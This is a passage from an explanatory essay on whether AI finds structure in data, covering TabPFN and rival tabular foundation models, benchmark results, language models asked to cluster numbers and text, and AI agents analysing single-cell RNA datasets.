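TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network) replaces all of these models with a single neural network, which its developers train once on artificial tables. Every real table is therefore new to it, which makes it a direct test of the claim that AI finds structure only in the kinds of data that people have prepared for it.

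### Training on artificial tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe a program that generated about 100 million tables. It makes each table as follows:

1. It draws the number of rows, the number of features and other general settings at random.
2. It draws a random causal diagram, which is a set of points joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop.
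3. It gives each arrow a random function. Some functions are small neural networks, some are decision trees, and some turn numbers into categories.
4. For each row, it feeds random noise into the points that have no causes and works along the arrows, adding more noise on the way, until every point has a value.
5. It picks some points as features and one as the target, and copies their values into the table. The remaining points stay hidden.
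6. It makes many of the tables messier, for example by distorting a feature's scale or leaving values out.

The columns have no names, and the numbers don't describe anything real. But a table might happen to have the same structure as data on a disease that raises two blood markers, or on a recession that lowers both wages and house prices.

The network is a transformer, the design that language models also use. It keeps a separate list of numbers for every cell and updates it by comparing the cell first with others in its row and then with others in its column. During training, the developers hid the target in some rows of each table and adjusted the network's weights so that it predicted the hidden entries better. Training took two weeks on eight graphics cards, and the weights stay fixed afterward. A user then gives the network a real table in which the target is known for some rows and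 missing for others. The network processes the whole table at once and fills in the missing entries, a form of in-context learning.

### The average that TabPFN approximates

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, state the prediction that the network learns to imitate:

p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) × p(D | φ) × p(φ) dφ

- y is the unknown target and x is the features of the same row.
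- D is the set of rows whose targets are known.
- φ is one process that could have generated the table, such as one causal diagram with its functions.
- p(φ) is the probability of that process before anybody sees the data. Simpler processes have a higher probability.
- p(D | φ) is how probable the known rows would be if φ had generated them.
- p(y | x, φ) is what φ predicts for the new row.

The formula averages the predictions of all possible processes, giving more weight to those that were likely to begin with and fit the known rows well. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

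For example, a doctor might know the diagnoses of three patients and want a prediction for a fourth.

| Patient | Age | Blood marker | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | Low | No |
| 2 | 42 | High | Yes |
| 3 | 70 | High | Yes |
| 4 | 68 | Low | ? |

Suppose only three processes are possible and they are equally likely at the start. In the first, 90% of people with a high marker and 10% of people with a low marker have the disease. In the second, 90% of people over 60 and 10% of younger people have it. In the third, everybody has a 50% chance of having it.

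| Process | Probability of the three known diagnoses | Weight | Chance that patient 4 has the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker matters | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 78% | 10% |
| Age matters | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 9% | 90% |
| Neither matters | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 13% | 50% |

The weighted average is 22%. A method that kept only the best-fitting process would give 10%, an overconfident estimate from only three patients. If the doctor added a healthy 71-year-old patient with a low marker, the average would fall to 14%.

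*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes a newer set of models of this type, notes that nobody can calculate the integral for realistic processes. Training avoids this calculation by penalising the network by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. If we generated millions of tables from the three processes above and kept those that matched the first three patients, patient 4 would have the disease in 22% of them. A network that answered "22%" would have the lowest average penalty, so training pushes the network towards that answer even though the network never computes the weights.

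The imitation is imperfect. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (Zhao, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of several such models whose predictions could not, in general, all come from one coherent probability distribution. The network's output also doesn't show which process it gives the most weight. TabPFN might predict the disease accurately from the marker without giving the doctor any reason to think that lowering the marker would prevent the disease.

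### The 2025 results

The version published in *Nature* in January 2025 handled up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 29 datasets where the target was a category and 28 where it was a number, all from two public collections. They compared it with methods including CatBoost, XGBoost, LightGBM, random forests (averages of many decision trees), linear models and simple neural networks. Each method learned from 90% of the rows and predicted the targets for the rest, and they repeated this ten times with different splits.

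With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds on the category datasets and did better than every rival, even when the rivals were tuned for four hours. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a model that predicts a disease, AUC is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After rescaling, TabPFN scored 0.939 without tuning and 0.952 with it, while CatBoost scored 0.752 and 0.822.

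The rescaling set the best result on each dataset to 1 and the worst to 0, which makes these gaps look bigger than they are. If the methods' real AUCs on a dataset ran from 0.80 to 0.84, a rescaled lead of 0.187 would be a real lead of less than 0.01. The running time leaves out the two weeks of training, though that happens only once. TabPFN is also slow at single predictions. With a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, it takes 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, whereas CatBoost takes 0.0002.

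TabPFN also remained accurate when the researchers added columns of shuffled values that carried no information, which often worsen neural networks' predictions. With half of the rows, it did as well as the next best method did with all of them.

### Successors, rivals and outside tests

Later versions accept much larger tables. The limits below come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model.

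| Version | Released | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The best-known rival is *TabICL* (2025), from the French research institute Inria. It reduces computation by compressing each row into one list of numbers before comparing rows. Its successor, *TabICLv2*, also learns from artificial tables. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report that, without any tuning, it beat a tuned version of TabPFN-2.5 that had received extra training on real data. They have published their training code and table generator.

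Prior Labs reports that the strongest variant of TabPFN-3.5 ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a public benchmark. By its figures, that variant wins 57% of comparisons with the best rival foundation model, a version of Google's TabFM, and 96% of those with the best conventional method. The company keeps secret how this variant works.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets by hand for *TabArena* and kept 51 that represented real prediction problems. In their first results, foundation models led on small datasets, while tuned trees and ordinary neural networks were still strong elsewhere. TabArena is only partly independent. One of the researchers was already at Prior Labs, and a year later two of the benchmark's four maintainers had ties to the company and a third had helped to write *TabICLv2*. The benchmark's data and code are public, so outsiders can check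 the rankings.

Many of the same people then built a harder benchmark, BeyondArena, on which their own models did less well. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets. On 70% of them, at least one foundation model won clearly or tied for best. Foundation models fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on "grouped" data, where the rows to predict come from a group missing from the known rows, such as a new hospital or country. *Beyond IID* concludes that the models "are not yet fully general for tabular data".

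The most thorough outside test comes from medicine. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive for five years. TabPFN did better than the best rival on two tasks and worse on ten. Most differences in AUC were below 0.02, and TabPFN typically took about 5.5 times as long to run.

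This comparison puts TabPFN at something of a disadvantage, because the researchers compared it on each task with whichever of twelve methods did best. They also filled gaps in the data with placeholder values, though TabPFN can handle gaps itself. But the earlier clinical studies they list don't favour TabPFN either. By their count, TabPFN did better in seven, conventional methods did better in seven, and the result depended on the task in another seven.

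*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares a newer version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but lower on two large collections of hospital records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). The developers' claim of a large and general lead therefore does not hold in medicine. Still, one network with no training on medical data comes close to the best of a dozen methods that people fitted to each task separately.

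### When real data differs from the artificial tables

According to *Seldon TFM family*, a model of this type works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones it was trained on. If this is right, the model's apparent generality depends on how many kinds of table its developers thought to include.

Zhao and colleagues measured how closely artificial tables resemble real ones for four models whose artificial tables they could recreate. They could not include TabPFN because its training code is not public. They described each table by 21 statistics, such as the share of missing values and the strength of the links between features, making each table a point in 21 dimensions. A real dataset counted as covered if it lay close enough to at least one of 1,024 artificial tables. The generator for TabICLv2 did best, but it covered only 57.9% of TabArena's category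 datasets. Models with better coverage also tended to predict better, but mostly because TabICLv2 led in both coverage and prediction. Once the researchers allowed for each model's average coverage, most of the relationship between coverage and prediction disappeared. This suggests that a model can do well on a table unlike those it trained on, although 21 statistics could easily miss the similarities that matter.

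An experiment in *Shaping the Prior* (2026) gives firmer evidence that the artificial tables matter. The researchers kept the network, training method and computing budget the same and changed only the tables. Real data often has misleading shortcuts, gaps that follow a pattern, and biases in who was included. Predictions on real data consistently improved when the researchers built such flaws into the artificial tables.

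Prior Labs made a similar fix after BeyondArena exposed the weakness on grouped data. To train TabPFN-3.5, it generated more realistic artificial tables with groups and with many features. The new version improved on every part of the benchmark, though tuned neural networks still lead on grouped data, on data ordered in time and on the largest tables. On grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches them, in an evaluation where Prior Labs departed slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure. This supports Roitblat's view of how much people contribute, because people had to find the gap in the model's training data and fill it.

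Predictions also get worse when the rows to predict differ from the known rows in the same table. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models on three datasets of this kind. In one, the models learned from voting data for other parts of the United States and then predicted who votes in the South. In another, they predicted which children had high levels of lead in their blood, and the known and unknown rows came from households at different levels of poverty. The researchers report that AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, least for voting and most for lead. Models that did better on rows similar to the known ones also tended to do better on dissimilar rows, as earlier work had found for conventional methods. Such differences therefore seem to affect foundation models much as they affect conventional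 methods.

TabPFN can do much worse on some data than its average score suggests. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), TabPFN-3.5 scored 79.8 overall but only 67.1 on its worst subgroup. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) covers 14 datasets on which changes in the data made TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 less accurate. The loss ranged from almost nothing to "catastrophic", and the paper proposes a way to detect the harmful cases. Prior Labs offers a partial remedy in *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows*, which adds a variant of TabPFN-3 for unusual data. The variant has the same weights and only rescales the inputs differently, so the user has to recognise that the data calls for it.

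### General in subject, narrow in its questions

The argument for calling TabPFN general is that people use it in many fields. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists published uses in stroke diagnosis, drug discovery and antibiotic dosing. Physicists have also applied TabPFN to the decay rates of unstable atomic nuclei, in *Systematic Study of Proton, Two-Proton, Alpha, and Cluster Radioactivity Half-Lives* (2026). The artificial tables it was trained on were not about these fields or any other subject. So if a "kind of data" means a subject, AI can find structure in kinds of data that people have not prepared for it.

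TabPFN also does some of the data preparation that Voss saw as hidden human intelligence. According to Prior Labs' *Changelog*, users no longer need to fill in missing values, turn categories into numbers, rescale features or remove outliers. Switching from thousands of dollars to dollars, which reversed the k-means result for the four people, makes no difference to TabPFN because it standardises every column. It can also identify which features matter, as the test with shuffled columns showed, but it does so by comparing the features with known targets, and a person has to choose the target.

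People also decide what a row stands for, what to measure and what the prediction is for. *Beyond IID* describes two analysts with the same bank transaction records, one who wants to find past frauds and another who wants to block new ones. The second analyst has to test a model on transactions that came after the ones it learned from, because testing on a random selection would make it look better than it is. The table doesn't show which of these goals an analyst has. Hollmann and colleagues advise users to keep applying their own skill to cleaning data, designing features and framing problems.

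TabPFN can also answer only a fixed range of questions. It predicts a category or a number, and Prior Labs directs users with more than 160 categories to an extension. It cannot request a missing measurement or flag a poorly chosen target. It is therefore narrow on the grid of Morris and colleagues. It learns to solve problems its developers did not know about, as Goertzel and Pennachin require of a general system, but only problems of one type.

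Grouping unlabelled data falls largely outside that type, although Hollmann and colleagues demonstrate some uses that come close. TabPFN can estimate how common a combination of values is, which helps flag very rare combinations as possible fraud or equipment faults. It can also generate new rows that resemble the real ones. When the researchers plotted its internal numbers for a table describing handwritten digits, the different digits lay further apart than in the raw data. This fits the separation test, but a two-dimensional plot of one dataset is much weaker evidence than correct predictions for held-back items.

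Other researchers had to build a separate network to find clusters. Zhao, Wang and Tan (2026) explain in *TabClustPFN* that this is harder than prediction because the table contains no known answers, the number of groups is unknown, and the group names are arbitrary, so swapping "group 1" and "group 2" must not count as an error. They designed new artificial tables, a new training objective and a new architecture to deal with this. The network determines the number of groups itself, and they report that it did better than existing methods on 44 real tables.

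That is one of the decisions in the choice test. But a network that receives only a table cannot adapt its grouping to the user's purpose. It would also need to take in a description of that purpose, as language models can.

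## Language models asked to group numbers

A simple way to test whether a language model can find groups is to write out some numbers and ask which ones belong together.

Wang, Ren and Wilson (2025), in *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models*, did this with lists of 10 to 50 points. They generated the points themselves, so they knew the right groups:

1. They chose two to five centres in one to four dimensions, drawing each coordinate at random between −10 and 10.
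2. They scattered a random number of points around each centre.
3. They varied how often points landed far from their centre, using the t-distribution. This is a bell-shaped curve with a setting called degrees of freedom. At 100 it is almost the same as the normal distribution. At 1, in the curve's standard form, about 6% of values lie more than 10 units from the centre, which is half the range the centres come from.

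They made 100 lists for each combination of settings, or 11,200 in total. The prompt contained the number of groups, an instruction to return only a label for each point, and then the points as text, with numbers rounded to two decimal places. It contained no solved examples.

The labels are arbitrary, so the scorer matches the model's labels to the true groups in whichever way makes the most points correct. Suppose that 0, 1 and 2 form one group and 10, 11, 12 and 100 form the other. With k = 2, k-means puts 100 on its own and the other six points together, because the total squared distance is then 154, compared with 5,945 for the correct grouping. The best matching counts four of the seven points as correct, so the one extreme value lowers k-means' score to 57%.

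Guessing labels at random for 30 points would also score 57% on average. The average is above 50% because, with two groups, swapping the labels turns any score below 50% into one above it.

### Results with and without extra training

Wang and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which anyone can download, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 series. The table gives the share of points each model put in the right group when the data had three groups in three dimensions. "8B" means the model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

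| Method | Most extreme values (1 degree of freedom) | 2 | 5 | Near-normal (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 68% | 89% | 95% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 90% | 94% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 55% | 61% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 91% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

GPT-4o's ten-point lead on the most extreme data is far larger than the standard errors, which are about 1.5 points. But the lead nearly disappears at 2 degrees of freedom, and k-means is slightly ahead at 5 and 100. GPT-4o therefore did better only where k-means has a well-known weakness. Other conventional methods cope better with extreme values, such as k-medoids, which uses actual items as centres and need not square the distances. Wang and colleagues compared the models only with k-means, so their results don't show that a language model can beat the best conventional method on this data.

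The researchers describe some of the data as high-dimensional, but it never has more than four dimensions. Clustering is difficult in hundreds or thousands of dimensions because the distances between points become nearly equal, a problem that hardly arises with four. GPT-4o's answers also depended on the order of the points. When the researchers shuffled lists with two groups, three dimensions and the most extreme values, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 8 percentage points, twice that of k-means.

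The last row of the table shows the Llama model's results after further training on about 100,000 correctly labeled lists. Even a Llama model with 1 billion parameters improved from 45% to 83% on the most extreme data, which put it ahead of GPT-4o. During this training, the models first learned to format their answers correctly and only later to group the points.

The extra training carried over to some data that the models had not practised on. The models did equally well at levels of extremeness between those in the training lists. The 8B model also did fairly well on lognormal data, which has a long tail on one side. Averaged over nine combinations of groups and dimensions, it scored 88%, k-means 86% and GPT-4o 84%. These gaps are small, and k-means scored highest in one of the nine combinations.

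The limits of the extra training were clearer with pictures. Wang and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, to fine-tune a model that accepts images. On two groups of ImageNet photographs from classes it had not trained on, the best version scored 99%, compared with 89% for k-means. But k-means scored higher on pictures of plant leaves (94% to 85%) and satellite images (86% to 79%). GPT-4o, with no extra training, did about as well as the fine-tuned models on both of these sets. Wang and colleagues count the fine-tuned models' results there as generalising to new kinds of image, and the scores are well above guessing.

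This pattern fits the argument that AI remains narrow, because the models improved greatly on the kind of data that people had prepared for them and much less on other kinds. Still, a model that groups several kinds of data moderately well is broader than k-means fitted to one table, and unlike k-means, it can change its grouping when the user asks.

Wang and colleagues tested this ability too, by asking for the same kinds of photographs to be grouped by object, colour, pattern, shape or texture. GPT-4o averaged 69%, while k-means averaged 75% even though it can't use the instruction. A model fine-tuned on grouping by different criteria averaged 90%. On a different set, photographs of people grouped by action, mood or location, the highest scores came from a model trained to group only by object. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to infer the aim of the grouping from the images.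 If so, a high score on this set doesn't show that the model followed the instruction.

### Groups inside the model and groups in its answer

Before its extra training, the Llama 3.1 8B model gave poor answers, but the right groups were partly visible in its internal calculations.

A transformer splits text into pieces called tokens. In each layer it updates every token using the tokens before it, and numbers called attention scores determine how much each earlier token counts. Wang and colleagues turned these scores into a grouping as follows:

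1. They ran a prompt through the model and recorded the attention scores in one layer, averaging over the several sets of scores that the layer calculates in parallel.
2. They kept only the tokens belonging to the data. Each point takes up several tokens, so they averaged the scores between all the tokens of one point and all the tokens of another. This gave a square table with a score for each pair of points.
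3. They corrected for the order of the points. The second point can draw only on the first point and itself, while the fiftieth can draw on all fifty. They scaled each row to add up to 1 and then multiplied it by its number of entries, so that the average entry was 1 in every row.
4. They made the table symmetric, so that the score from A to B equalled the score from B to A.
5. They applied spectral clustering, which treats the points as a network and the scores as the strength of the links. It calculates new coordinates that place strongly linked points close together, and then groups the points by those coordinates.

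The model's stated answers grouped 74% of points correctly, and its attention scores grouped 85% correctly at the best layer. These figures match the averages for the easiest data in the paper's detailed results, two groups of near-normal points in one to three dimensions. The averages for other conditions are weaker.

| Llama 3.1 8B, two groups | Stated answer | Attention, best layer | Attention, layer 23 |
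|---|---|---|---|
| Near-normal data, as released | 74% | 85% | 84% |
| Most extreme data, as released | 67% | 73% | 69% |
| Near-normal data, fine-tuned | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| Most extreme data, fine-tuned | 91% | 81% | 76% |

The researchers needed the correct groups to identify the best layer, which gives that column an unfair advantage. Using layer 23 every time removes most of that advantage and still leaves a gap of ten points on near-normal data, but only two on the most extreme data.

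At least on easy data, the model's best layer separated the groups more accurately than its stated answers did. The gap grew with the number of dimensions. On near-normal data, accuracy at the best layer rose from 79% in one dimension to 88% in three, because extra features make the groups easier to tell apart, while the accuracy of the stated answers fell from 77% to 71%.

The attention scores suggest that, before fine-tuning, the model had useful information about similarity but did not use it when it produced the labels. Points in the same group were strongly linked to one another, but the labels in the model's answer were not linked in the same pattern to the points or to other labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that explicit clustering tasks are very rare in the text that models train on. After fine-tuning, the labels showed the pattern too, and the model's answers became more accurate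 than the groups in the attention scores. Attention scores therefore don't limit how accurate the model's answers can be, since other internal numbers also carry information.

The 85% deserves limited weight, however, because k-means scored 99% from the raw coordinates on near-normal points in two groups and three dimensions. The groups were already separate in the input, and the model's attention preserved that separation imperfectly. Passing the separation test means much more when the raw data doesn't already show the groups.

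Text is such a case, because two film reviews can share most of their words and express opposite opinions. *CLUBench* (Xiao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models separate texts. Each model converted the documents into lists of numbers called embeddings, which ordinary clustering methods then grouped without any labels. The documents came from five collections of about 6,600 to 10,000 items each: newsgroup posts, emails, film reviews, news stories and scientific abstracts.

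| Source of the embeddings | k-means, average accuracy | Spectral clustering, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 42% | 57% |
| Llama 3 | 70% | 73% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 79% | 80% |

On the emails, k-means scored 59% with BERT's embeddings and 97% with OpenAI's. On the film reviews, its score rose from 54% to 83%, although it had no instruction to group them by opinion rather than by type of film. The clustering method was the same each time, so the improvement came from how the language models arranged the texts. These embeddings have a thousand or more dimensions, compared with four in the tests with numbers.

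Xiao and colleagues warn that models may have been trained on public benchmark data, which would inflate such scores. Even so, the contrast with their results on numbers is large. Language models are good at separating the kind of data they were trained on, as expected from the argument about narrowness, but that kind of data covers almost every subject people write about.

### Tests on real tables

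Results on artificial points may not hold for real measurements. In *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?*, Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning) on nine tables of at most 500 rows each. For the prediction tasks, the prompt included rows with known answers, much like the input TabPFN receives.

When the answer was a category, the language models often did about as well as conventional methods. In naming an iris flower's species from four measurements, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, compared with 93% for logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and 100% for TabPFN. In predicting a kidney complication of lupus, GPT-4o scored 83%, the same as TabPFN but below logistic regression at 89%. In predicting bankruptcy, GPT-5 scored 100%, but only 80% with more thinking. The bankruptcy scores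 move in steps of ten points, which suggests that the test set had ten companies and that the two results differ by only two of them.

The models were much worse at predicting quantities. Pavlidis and colleagues measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. TabPFN scored 0.51 when predicting the progression of diabetes. Three language models scored between −0.17 and −1.41, and the data were too long for the other three to take as input. When predicting the response of a motor, GPT-5 scored 0.89 with more thinking and −0.21 with less, while TabPFN scored 0.97. A third comparison is unusable because the published figures for the conventional methods repeat those for the motor, apparently by mistake.

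For clustering, Pavlidis and colleagues used scores that don't need a correct answer. The main one is the silhouette. For each item, a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

In the example of the four people, with incomes in thousands of dollars, A is 20.1 from B, 40.0 from C and 47.0 from D. In the split by age, a is 20.1 and b is 43.5, so A's silhouette is 0.54. In the split by income, A's silhouette is −0.16 because A is closer on average to the other group than to its own. A grouping's score is the average silhouette of all its items.

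| Dataset | k-means | Best conventional method | Best language model | Worst language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping-centre customers (200 rows, 4 features) | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Wholesale clients (440 rows, 7 features) | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.07 | −0.28 |
| Two half-moons (300 points, 2 features) | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Pavlidis and colleagues conclude that standard methods consistently did better on all three datasets. In their figures, however, GPT-5 with more thinking had the best silhouette score on the customer dataset. It did poorly on the other two, so their general conclusion is still reasonable.

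It is less clear what the experiment measured. In the description of the method, the models assign groups from the raw numbers, which would be the statement test. The discussion of the results attributes the groups to the models' "embeddings", which would make it closer to the separation test. The silhouette is also a questionable measure for the half-moons, which curve around each other. It favours compact groups, so a wrong cut straight across both moons can score higher than the correct grouping. DBSCAN, which follows dense regions and suits such shapes, scored 0.38 on them, below k-means. But most of the language models scored under 0.14, and the bias towards compact groups is unlikely to explain scores that low.

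Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by using tables with known classes. They gave Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini six small tables, along with the number of groups, and measured accuracy by matching the models' labels to the known classes.

| Dataset (rows, groups) | k-means | Spectral clustering | Llama 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echocardiogram (61, 2) | 87% | 92% | 59% | 75% | 93% |
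| World12d (150, 5) | 82% | 92% | 50% | 49% | 22% |
| Hepatitis (80, 2) | 78% | 84% | 71% | 53% | 54% |
| Zoo (101, 7) | 81% | 79% | 38% | 57% | 26% |
| SPECTF heart scans (80, 2) | 74% | 76% | 89% | 53% | 50% |
| Image segmentation (210, 7) | 67% | 74% | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| **Average** | **78%** | **83%** | **68%** | **61%** | **44%** |

A language model had the best score on three of the six tables, but it was not the same model each time, so someone with a new table would have no way of knowing which model to trust. GPT-5 mini narrowly won on the echocardiograms but did no better than chance on the other five tables, where its adjusted Rand index was between −0.03 and 0. Random groupings average zero on this version of the Rand index.

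Llama 4's perfect score is suspicious, given that the best conventional method in the comparison reached only 74%. The dataset is public, so Llama 4 might have been trained on it. The dataset also has seven equal groups of 30 rows, and if the rows were sorted by group, a model could get everything right by labelling them in blocks of 30. The heart scans, where Llama 4 also won, consist of two equal groups of 40. Shuffling the rows and slightly altering the numbers would test both explanations.

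The conventional methods also had help. Across all 131 datasets in *CLUBench*, spectral clustering and k-means both averaged 59% with default settings. Spectral clustering, the leading method, averaged 69% when Xiao and colleagues used the true classes to pick the best settings for each dataset, which a person with unlabelled data can't do. Much of its apparent skill therefore comes from the researchers' choice of settings.

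### Whether grouping numbers unaided is a fair test

Most statisticians would group 50 points by plotting them or running a program, not by reading a list of coordinates, and many language models can now write and run programs too. A model that ran k-means on near-normal data with three groups and three dimensions would score about 97%, however badly it did unaided. The argument that AI is narrow also compares it with people, but none of these studies gave people the same lists. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is narrow.

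The prompts made the task even more artificial. Wang and colleagues allowed only labels in the answer, and Xiao and colleagues explicitly ruled out explanations and code. Xiao and colleagues also gave the models numbers without feature names, partly because many of the benchmark's tables have none. The features in the zoo data include whether an animal has hair, lays eggs or produces milk. If a model saw those names instead of only digits, it could use what it knows about mammals and birds, which is the sort of subject knowledge Hennig considers necessary for a sensible grouping.

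Still, the unaided test is useful for finding out what a model can detect by itself, which matters even when the model can run code. In the example with the extreme value of 100, k-means returns its bad grouping without any warning. A model that relies on k-means has to notice the problem and choose another method, or at least draw a plot and recognise that something is wrong.

Access to code also makes the statement test much easier, but not the choice test. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, people chose the features, the scales and the number of groups in advance, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether a model could choose them.

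Another limit is that none of these three studies tested a model released in 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest current systems. The more recent *Can a Vision-Language Model Tune Clustering In Context?* (Ranatunga, Goulart and Papalexakis, 2026) cites *In-Context Clustering* and uses a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. It uses a different test, in which the model looks at plots and controls k-means. This is closer to how a person would work.

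In each round, k-means groups the data and a program plots the result. The model compares the plot with three examples, scores it from 1 to 10, and proposes a new number of groups and a way of choosing the starting centres. The loop ends when the score reaches 8, when the model's scores or proposals stop changing, or after ten rounds. On 100 artificial datasets, the final groupings had silhouette scores fairly close to those from trying every available setting, although the model never received these scores. The model needed fewer than five rounds on average, whereas trying every setting took 18 or 58 runs.

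This covers part of the choice test, since the model picked the number of groups itself, but people still chose the features, the scales and the method, k-means. In a preliminary test, Ranatunga and colleagues showed the model pairs of groupings and counted the one with the higher silhouette as better. The model was almost always right about clear or overlapping groups, and much worse with many small groups or pure noise. They liken this to how a person would do, though they tested no people. The best answer for noise is that there are no groups, but the model couldn't give it because the loop required at least two.

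## AI agents given a dataset and a research question

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. Software around the model, called a harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. An agent given a dataset usually inspects the files, writes a short program, runs it, reads the output or error message, and revises the program until it has an answer to submit.

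An AI agent can run k-means or almost any other published method in a line or two of code, so the open question is how well it chooses a method and judges the result.

### The choices in one analysis

Biologists can measure gene activity in single cells by counting the RNA molecules that each gene has produced. People have about 20,000 genes, and different types of cell use different ones. A blood sample might give a table with 5,000 rows, one per cell, and 20,000 columns, one per gene. The table doesn't include the cells' types, so an analyst has to make a series of choices to work out which types are present.

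The analyst first filters out rows that don't represent healthy single cells. Damaged cells leak RNA, so a common rule is to drop cells that show activity in only a few genes. But neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, naturally contain little RNA, and a strict cutoff can delete them all. A lax filter can keep rows that combine two cells. If the equipment catches a T cell and a B cell together, their shared row shows the genes of both, and enough of these rows can look like a new hybrid type.

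The next choice is how to scale the counts, since the equipment captures more RNA from some cells than from others.

| Cell | Molecules counted | T-cell gene | B-cell gene | The two genes per 10,000 molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T cell 1 | 2,000 | 4 | 0 | 20 and 0 |
| T cell 2 | 10,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 and 0 |
| B cell | 2,000 | 0 | 4 | 0 and 20 |

By the raw counts, T cell 1 is 16 away from the other T cell and 5.7 from the B cell, so a method based on distance would pair it with the B cell. After scaling, it is 0 away from the other T cell and 28.3 from the B cell. But scaling erases real differences in how much RNA cells contain, which is a mistake if the purpose is to find unusually active cells.

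The analyst then has to reduce the number of dimensions. Suppose two types of cell differ by 2 standard deviations on each of 20 genes, and all 20,000 genes vary independently within a type. The squared distance between two cells of the same type averages 40,000, with a standard deviation of 400. The average for cells of different types is 40,080, and this difference of 80 is too small to stand out from the random variation. If the analyst uses just the 20 informative genes, the averages are 40 and 120, and the standard deviation within a type is about 13, so the two types are easy to tell apart.

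Nobody knows in advance which 20 genes those are. A common rule is to keep the 2,000 or so genes that vary most across all the cells, but this can hide a rare type by discarding the genes that mark it. If a gene is 4 units more active in half of the 5,000 cells, the difference adds 4 to its variance, but the same difference in only 25 cells adds 0.08. The rule can also create misleading groups. If a laboratory processed half the cells on Monday and half on Tuesday, small differences in procedure might affect thousands of genes, and the clearest split in the data would be between the two days.

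To form the groups, analysts often link each cell to its nearest neighbours and run the Louvain algorithm, which searches for sets of cells with more links among themselves than expected by chance. Its resolution setting controls how finely the cells are divided. A low resolution may merge helper and killer T cells, while a high one may separate resting cells from dividing cells of the same type. Either result could be right, depending on whether the analyst wants to count the main types or see which cells are responding to an infection.

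Finally, the analyst names each group by looking up the genes that are most active in it. Testing whether the groups differ significantly on some genes is a poor way to check them, because the algorithm used those genes to form the groups, so they nearly always differ. If we cut a single bell curve at its mean, the averages of the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations even though there was only one group.

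An agent can write the code for all of these steps, and every wrong choice described here would run without an error message.

### Benchmarks built from published studies

To test agents on real data, researchers usually start from a published study and ask the agent to recover its results. *DiscoveryBench* (Majumder et al., 2024) treats a discovery as a relationship between variables in some context, and leaves one of these parts for the agent to find. It has 264 tasks extracted by hand from more than 20 papers and 903 artificial ones, according to the survey *LLM4SR* (2025). The agent receives a research question and data, and must answer with a hypothesis that the data support. *AstaBench* (2025) gives an example question about how urban land use affected the invasion of introduced plants in Catalonia. The question need not use the dataset's own terms, so the agent may have to work out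 which columns represent land use and invasion. That is part of the choice test, although people posed the question and picked a dataset that could answer it.

Biology has a harder series of tests. The original BixBench (2025) set short data-analysis tasks. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) set much larger ones to test whether agents could carry out a whole study from raw data.

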